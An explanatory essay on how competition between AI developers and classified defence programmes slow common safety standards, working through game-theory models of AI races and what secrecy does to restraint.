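# How company rivalry and secret defence programmes obstruct common standards for advanced AI

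## What a common standard would be, and why rivals might not adopt one

Companies and armed forces in several countries are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), much of it out of public view. A common standard is a safety requirement that all the rivals follow. One example would be a rule that nobody releases a new model until outside testers have checked whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such standards have come slowly, both for the most capable AI models and for military robots. One explanation is the rivalry itself, because safety work takes time and a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't.

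A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival may get there first, and developers can compete without racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, points out that firms can agree on a level of safety work and still compete over research.

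### Who writes the rules

Four kinds of document can contain a safety requirement, and they differ a good deal in force.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Expert committees at a standards body, with many members from industry | Whoever adopts it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory | Loss of a certificate or a customer |
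| Company safety framework | The company itself | That company | Criticism from outside, protest from staff |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one | Every developer within its reach | Fines, court orders, a ban on sale |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that join; companies only through national law | Protest, sanctions, withdrawal by other parties |

A technical standard describes a test or process in enough detail that two firms can carry it out the same way and an auditor can check them. A safety framework is a set of rules that a company publishes, and can rewrite, on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. European product law often gives voluntary standards legal weight by setting a goal and leaving the method to a standards body.

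Government rules can be short-lived too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the US government until President Trump rescinded it.

A common standard could require safety checks, which would leave developers free to advance as fast as they can pass them, or it could limit how fast all developers advance capabilities. A company could willingly accept shared tests and still refuse any limit on pace.

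The main venues for this work are:

- ISO/IEC, the partnership of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes voluntary standards on AI
- CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, which draft standards to support the European Union's AI Act
- national AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models and develop methods for testing them
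- the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition)
- the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which have produced non-binding declarations since 2023

### When cutting safety always pays

Safety work costs money and may make a company lose its lead. Askell and colleagues write that the first firm to market can gain early access to scarce data, hardware and researchers, as well as customers who find it hard to switch. Much of the harm from a carelessly made product falls on people who never bought it. In the extreme case, one developer creates a risk of disaster that everyone bears.

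Drug companies also compete to be first, but they generally don't skip clinical trials. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, liability law and wary customers, which together make safety failures expensive for the firm responsible. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that AI still lacked most of these checks. Askell and colleagues concede that their argument assumes arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Some research on other markets finds that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes, and where that holds, firms have less reason to hurry.

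Suppose it doesn't hold, and two developers, A and B, each choose between doing full safety work and cutting it. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), where they apply to a choice between racing and holding back.

| | B does full safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A does full safety work** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety work** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

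If B does its safety work, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by cutting it, because cutting wins the lead. If B cuts, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by cutting. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and B can reason the same way. So both cut and get 2 instead of the 3 they could have had, because neither gains a lead and both live with the extra danger.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play a hundred rounds. RAND had recruited the mathematicians to think about military strategy. The result depends only on the order in which each side ranks the outcomes. Being the only one to cut safety must rank first, followed by both staying safe, then both cutting safety, and finally being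 the only careful one.

The outcome in which both cut is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If A alone turned careful, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The outcome in which both are careful is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 if it alone cut.

### When each would be careful if sure of the other

Suppose a developer that cuts safety alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would ruin the winner along with everyone else, or because a short lead is worth little. If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too (3 against 2). If B cuts, A still does best by cutting (2 against 0). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both do full safety work and one in which both cut.

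Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to join him.

A's trust in B can be expressed as *p*, the probability A gives to B being careful. Askell and colleagues treat cooperation as rational when its expected payoff is higher than the payoff from defecting. With the new figures, being careful brings A an average of 3*p* and cutting corners brings 2 whatever B does, so A should be careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be careful will therefore cut corners, even though it would much prefer both to be careful. If fear of disaster lowers the value of both cutting corners from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, and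 A should cut corners even if it is certain that B won't.

The two games therefore need different remedies. In a stag hunt the players need assurance, and inspections or shared test results may be enough, because neither wants to cheat a partner it trusts. In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking a promise, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A regulator could do this by fining any developer that cuts safety work. With the original figures, a fine of a little over 1 point turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine above 2 makes careful work the better choice whatever the rival does. A fairly weak penalty could thus be useful if the rivals also had good grounds to trust each other.

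Askell and colleagues argue that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. They also compare two US programmes of industry self-regulation. The nuclear operators' programme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

### Which game developers are in

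Writers on AI disagree about this, in large part over how bad an accident would be and how much a lead is worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt (which it calls a "trust dilemma"), because the race would endanger the winner too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against racing. They present the table above as the view of those who favour a race, then revise it. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste adds to many separate risks, and of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the revised figures support restraint less than this suggests. Against a rival that holds back, racing and restraint now both score 3. Against a rival that races, racing still scores 1 and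 restraint 0, so a developer with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race. Trust could make restraint the better choice only if racing alone were worth less than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their figures may understate the danger, since human extinction could be much worse than defeat. They add that a country's decision to race can persuade its opponent that racing is necessary, so belief in a race may help to bring one about.

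A third answer is that it depends on how close the rivals are and what they fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. As the perceived cost of losing control of the technology rises, the game can become a stag hunt, and eventually one in which each state pauses whatever the other does. In another region of the model, which no symmetrical table can show, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its thresholds depend on figures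 that nobody has measured. Still, the idea that the same two rivals could move from one game to another as their fears change seems right to methodical readers of either camp.

Rivals may also face several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. It matches standard-setting to coordination games, in which everyone wants to agree but may disagree on what to choose. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would still rather sit together. Two developers that both want a common test can likewise stall over whose to use.

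All of these tables simplify. Askell and colleagues list some omissions: safety work comes in degrees, a firm may neglect it without meaning to, and rivals may misread each other's conduct. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race model allows for degrees by letting each developer choose any level of safety. Real developers also meet repeatedly, which gives them a chance to punish bad behaviour later. John Nash saw in the 1950s that the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when a prisoner's dilemma has no fixed end. But the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) notes that the standard results require players who are patient and can see each other's moves perfectly. AI developers often can't see each other's moves that clearly.

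### Two kinds of secrecy

Commercial secrecy is a company's protection of trade secrets such as its training methods, internal test results and next release date. It also produces hidden capability, which is progress that rivals and the public cannot yet see. A standards committee can buy a company's product and examine it, but it may not learn how the company built the system or which checks the company skipped. The committee will also struggle to judge how much a proposed test would cost or whether anyone can pass it. The company can lift this secrecy when it likes, for instance by showing results to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and a law can compel it to.

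Classification is a state's legal restriction of defence information, and officials decide what can be shared. A contractor could commit a crime by sharing its test results. Classification can hide a system's purpose, its failures in the field and sometimes its existence, and a committee can't write a test for a weapon it doesn't know about. Grey and Segerie warn that states may sign safety agreements and carry on in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. A company with a defence contract may keep both commercial and classified secrets.

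Either kind of secrecy makes both assurance and enforcement harder. Assurance requires one developer to see that another is careful, and enforcement requires a regulator or treaty partner to detect a breach. Both therefore depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that racing makes the problem worse, because a developer in a hurry has more reason to hide ideas that competitors might copy.

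### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models to work out what would follow if developers had certain payoffs. The models are good for finding which quantities matter, such as the size of a lead or the severity of an accident, but they can't establish what a real company board or defence ministry wants.

Experiments add actual choices, by people or by AI systems playing a part, but the experimenter still picks the payoffs. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, once the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. Unsafe choices in such a game are weak evidence about developers who would lose at every step if all were careless.

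The written record on companies is fairly solid. Comparing a company's dated safety framework with later editions shows what it promised and what it took back. Motives are harder to establish, since a firm that shortens a test just after a rival's launch may have been hurrying or may have found the test useless. Drafts and minutes from standards bodies and arms talks show who objected to what, and when. Slow progress alone is little evidence of rivalry, because bodies that work by consensus are also slow on subjects where nobody is racing.

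Histories of secret programmes can show that a state hid work from its treaty partners, and sometimes how. But historians can study only the programmes that came to light, and those that stayed hidden may have been better run or more dangerous. Readers can check on paper whether a proposed agreement would supply the assurance or penalties that a given game requires, but only a trial could show whether rivals would keep to it under pressure.

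## Models in which each developer chooses its level of safety once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rival developers who can each choose any level of safety. It calculates how much safety they would give up and how likely a disaster would then be. Several later models extend it or change one of its assumptions.

### Capability minus safety

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

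Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change the winner if μ is 20. But if μ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat a careful rival of the highest capability by taking no precautions.

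If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they therefore choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The difference is *es*, so the expected gain is ε × *es*/μ.
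- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss from a small cut in safety balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that value is more than 1 the teams choose full safety. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because adding teams reduces the loss from a cut but doesn't change the gain. A team in a crowded race will probably not win, so its own carelessness will probably never matter.

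If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the largest risks because they are furthest behind.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the best team's lead over the second best, Δ, matters. To overtake, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The runner-up finds this worthwhile only if the leader's safety level exceeds Δ/*e*, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

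For μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Their own only | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the more capable team wins. The higher of two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3, which gives the figure of 0.33. The zero above it depends on the choice of μ = 2, the lowest value at which two such teams reach full safety. At μ = 1.5 they would run a risk of 0.25.

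Halving enmity helps in every case except the two already at zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share very large profits, might also reduce it.

### What rivals know about one another

In each column the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing can't adjust their safety to their position, whereas a team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Leaders have close rivals more often than all the teams are weak, so public information can be much more dangerous than private information when capability matters a lot. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 20, the risk is about 0.3 per cent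 if teams know only their own capability and 5 per cent if they know each other's.

This is a poor argument for secrecy, though, because the safest case requires teams to be ignorant even of their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was nearly true in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now test their own models before release and can try a rival's once it is on sale, so they are somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases. Private information can also be riskier than public information. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 with private information and 0.67 with public information.

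Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question another part of the result. In the original model, the state with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a higher score only improves a state's chances, and "decisiveness" is how much a small lead improves them. Public information is then safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. Rivals have less reason to cut safety if they learn that they are far apart and more if they learn that they are close, but the second effect is larger only when a small lead is likely to settle the race. As an example of the first effect, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

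Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their model doesn't include agreements, so it can't be used to compare that harm with the benefit of ignorance. It also covers only information about capability. A common standard needs information about precautions, although an outside test of whether an AI model can help to build a weapon will reveal something about both.

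### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should step in. It models AI development as a race of *W* rounds between two developers. In each round the developers share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize, *B*. A safe developer pays a cost, *c*, in every round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast (*s* now means speed). In any round the unsafe developer may be caught, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that round. Over the whole race it also runs a risk, *r*, of a disaster that wipes out its payoff.

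Han and colleagues give each developer a fixed strategy for the race: always safe, always unsafe, or safe at first and then copying the rival's last move. They then calculate which strategy spreads in a simulated population of 100, where developers tend to imitate those who earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium.

In their main example *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market hardly matters. Ignoring the market, a developer's average payoff per round is roughly:

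| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 150(1 − *r*) | 75(1 − *r*) |

An unsafe winner gets 150 instead of 100 because it finishes in two-thirds of the time. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 75(1 − *r*), which requires *r* to be above 0.33. But for safety to spread, a safe developer must also earn more than an unsafe one when half their rivals are safe. That requires 50 to be more than 225(1 − *r*), so *r* must be above 0.78.

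Those two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), divide short races into three zones:

- If *r* is below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it. Han and colleagues think that enforcing safety here would do harm by holding back innovation.
- If *r* is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads although everyone would earn more if all were safe. Regulation helps.
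- If *r* is above 0.78, safety spreads without a regulator.

The bottom zone covers races with up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. These races count as acceptable in the model only because a disaster does no harm beyond wiping out a developer's payoff, so the result should not reassure anybody. Han and colleagues also try a version in which the disaster wipes out the safe rival's earnings too, and the thresholds for short races don't change. But neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could kill them, safety would become worth enforcing at a risk far below 0.33.

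The model is more useful for understanding inspections. In a short race, exposure costs an unsafe developer at most a few points of market income, while the prize is worth 100 per round. The result is the same in a version where the developer keeps losing market income for many rounds after being caught. Catching cheats will therefore change little unless the penalty also threatens the prize, for example by barring the winner from releasing its system.

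In a long race, where the same prize takes a million rounds to reach, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and developers earn mainly from the market. Suppose an unsafe developer has an even chance of being caught in each round. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.5(1 − *r*) each, so both would be better off unsafe if the risk *r* is below a third. Yet safety spreads at any level of risk, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, which again makes sense only if the disaster is a business failure.

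Retaliation also works better in a long race. Without inspections, a developer that is always safe can compete with unsafe ones only if *r* is above 0.64. One that starts safe and then copies its rival can do so if *r* is above 0.25, because an unsafe rival has an advantage over it only in the first round. In a short race, copying does not change the thresholds, because the prize is won before the developer can respond.

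Companies may not know which kind of race they are in. Han and colleagues also note that exposed misconduct could slow the whole field down, and that advanced AI might require several races on different timescales instead of one.

### Differences among developers

In the basic version, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where each developer competes with its neighbours and may copy them. The results barely change on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, but they change a lot on a scale-free network, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. Unsafe development then becomes less common at almost all levels of risk, in both short and long races, and the effect is stronger if a developer's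 neighbours also tend to compete with one another.

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a well-connected minority and let others imitate it. That might work for the thousands of firms that build products on top of AI models. It's harder to apply to frontier developers, because there are far fewer of them than the 100 to 1,024 members of the simulated populations. Imitation also depends on seeing what a successful rival did, which commercial secrecy often hides.

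Developers can also differ in how much they want to win. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A developer that is stricter than another can loosen its restrictions to the other's level without adding to the danger, because the danger depends on the loosest restrictions. All developers therefore end up equally loose, and whether a given level can last depends only on the developer that most wants to win. In this model, a company that adopts a safety framework alone does not make the world safer.

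The pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that only the most reckless developer affects the risk. If each developer could cause its own accident, one company's care would remove one source of danger even if its rivals stayed careless.

### How many competitors

Adding rivals raises the risk in most of these models. In the table for *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk at full enmity rises from zero with two ignorant teams to 0.60 with five. In Han and colleagues' short race, increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the upper edge of the middle zone from 0.78 to 0.94, so regulation would help in many more cases. A bigger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

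Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms divide the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

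They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative, but the firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by her own school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits would relieve the pressure on their own firms.

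The effect of restricting computing power depends on the same cutoff. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety as well as speed, but in a crowded industry they make a disaster more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if the industry had already shrunk to two or three firms. These results assume that firms divide their resources purely by expected payoff, and the model doesn't show how many real companies would be too many.

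Polborn's earlier paper finds the opposite, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more reduces recklessness. Let *N* be the number of developers, π the value of winning to the developer that most wants to win (with a catastrophe valued at −1) and α the extent to which a stronger technology decides the contest. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* = *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)απ).

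For π = 0.1 and α = 3, this gives a risk of 6.7 per cent with two developers and 4.5 per cent with five. For α = 30 it gives 42 and 32 per cent, even though the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from winning. But the formula only ensures that no developer gains by departing slightly from the common level. If developers can also make larger changes, Polborn's own equilibrium condition gives a risk of about 38 per cent with five developers and α = 30. More rivals still reduce the risk, but by less than the formula implies. There is also always a second equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible.

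The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who bears the consequences of recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a careless team in a large field will probably lose and do no harm. In Polborn's model, the developer with the loosest safety endangers itself whether or not it wins. As rivals join, it becomes less likely to gain from loosening safety a little more, but its share of the danger doesn't shrink.

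*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that the effect of adding competitors depends on how the industry's total danger changes with the number of companies. In the model, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, each company chooses one fixed share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If total danger at a given share stays the same however many companies there are, each newcomer makes the others race harder, because each company now accounts for a smaller part of the danger. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because there are more sources of it. The second assumption seems closer to reality, since separate companies can make separate mistakes, and it weakens Polborn's case for welcoming more competitors.

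### What the assumptions leave out

The assumption of a single winner is the most convenient of these and probably the least accurate for today's market, where several companies sell models of similar capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by letting the loser's level of safety also affect the risk. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, because a state's own precautions then protect it less and it has less reason to take them.

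The developers also choose only once, so they can't respond if a rival chooses less safety. In *Falling Behind*, the experiment described earlier, people playing a similar race did respond, and tended to repeat their opponent's last move. Letting developers revise their choices may also change the result on secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can change speed at any moment, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

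Developers in the basic models also cannot make binding promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down as well. But in Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule on speed. Their response also depends on how the prize is divided, and under some divisions they have no reason to follow.

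Finally, in these models safety always reduces speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract each point of safety from a developer's speed. This has some basis, since safety research and capability research use the same chips, as Gan points out. But safety work can also win customers. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, the careful developer takes over the market of a rival caught cutting corners, and that is enough to make safety spread. This could happen among frontier developers only if customers found out about a company's poor safety work and left because of it before the company had gained a decisive advantage.

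## Models of restraint over time, and what hidden progress does to it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather slow down might not. In models that run over time, such as theirs, each developer can watch the other and change course.

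### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 working paper by the same two economists, models two firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good at any moment.

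A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they run a hazard of λ a year. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), with no hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to yearly growth at a cost of λ, and both firms prefer pacing when

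λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and racing together makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year (α − β = 0.10), the cutoff is a hazard of 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 per cent a year. Faster safety work lowers the cutoff, to 2 per cent if *g* is 0.8. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further above the threshold, λ is an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about harm to other people would accept pacing at a lower hazard.

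Preferring joint restraint doesn't by itself produce it. Take α = 0.30, β = 0.20, a hazard of 8 per cent and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year. If each firm had to pick one speed and keep it for ever, the model's profit formula would give the first firm these values, in years of current profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| **Firm races** | 12.5 | 5.6 |

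This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms race and get 5.6 instead of the 6.7 they would get if both paced. But a firm can get 12.5 by racing only if its rival keeps pacing while falling behind. If the rival sees the change at once and races too, the firm that raced first gets about 5.6. The threat of that response is enough to keep both firms pacing, and the game becomes a stag hunt. When the firms start level and see each other's moves instantly, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing.

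### Three ranges of risk

The model centres on two strategies. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may push on for a while and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. They pause if they are a little above it and race if they are far above it.

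With the figures used above, the results divide as follows:

- Below a hazard of 5 per cent a year, the racing profile is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- Between 5 and 15 per cent, both profiles are equilibria.
- Above 15 per cent, which is (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and the racing profile is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

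In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone against a rival that never will gets 3.0 instead of 5.6. They need some reason to expect restraint from each other, and the model doesn't give them one.

If the firms start far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means too much lost growth and continued danger, because an existing system stays dangerous during a pause. In the example, level firms that would have to wait more than about 19 months race for ever, even under the pacing profile. Both firms in the model can see the threshold, but nobody has located it for real AI systems, so two companies could disagree about whether they have passed it.

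### The longer progress stays hidden, the more cheating pays

Companies usually know what their next model can do well before anyone outside does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this hidden capability with a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. Even if the rival then races too, it never closes the gap, so the firm that cheated earns more until a disaster comes.

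It is therefore no longer enough for both firms to prefer pacing, and below the upper cutoff pacing survives only if the lag is short. With the same illustrative figures, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 2.2 years at a hazard of 8 per cent, but only about four months at 5.5 per cent, just above the level at which the firms begin to prefer pacing. Secrecy thus does the most damage where the case for restraint is already marginal. Above 15 per cent the lag stops mattering, because racing loses money even against a rival that never finds out. But racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every lag.

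This version's assumption that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody is doubtful, because companies already use unreleased AI agents for their own work, and those agents could cause an accident. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on its progress before release.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh get a starker result from somewhat different assumptions. They assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. But if firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain.

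The model then allows each firm to suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, better detection can do harm before it does good, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither wants to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only once detection is fast enough. Regulators who make AI development slightly more transparent could therefore weaken restraint that was already fragile.

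### Two reasons to hurry

Gan tries to estimate how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule on speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each devote a fixed share of computing power to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later step less dangerous.

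The three companies have two reasons to hurry. First, a company that finishes early is more likely to win commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a disaster at any company destroys the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when it decides how fast to go.

Gan calculates how large a cut in accumulated hazard would persuade a company to delay for one more month. If the companies decide together, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because it covers the cost of waiting for their money. A company that counts only a third of the loss needs three times that, or 0.75 points. Competition adds another 7.5 points, so a racing company would accept the delay only for a cut of about 8.3 points.

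Taking away each cause in turn gives these results (Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the second row):

| What pushes the companies to hurry | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest alone | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The shared hazard alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
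| Neither, under a common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If each company is first made to count all the danger it creates, that closes 42 points, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27, or 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because each cause magnifies the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65 per cent of it to the contest.

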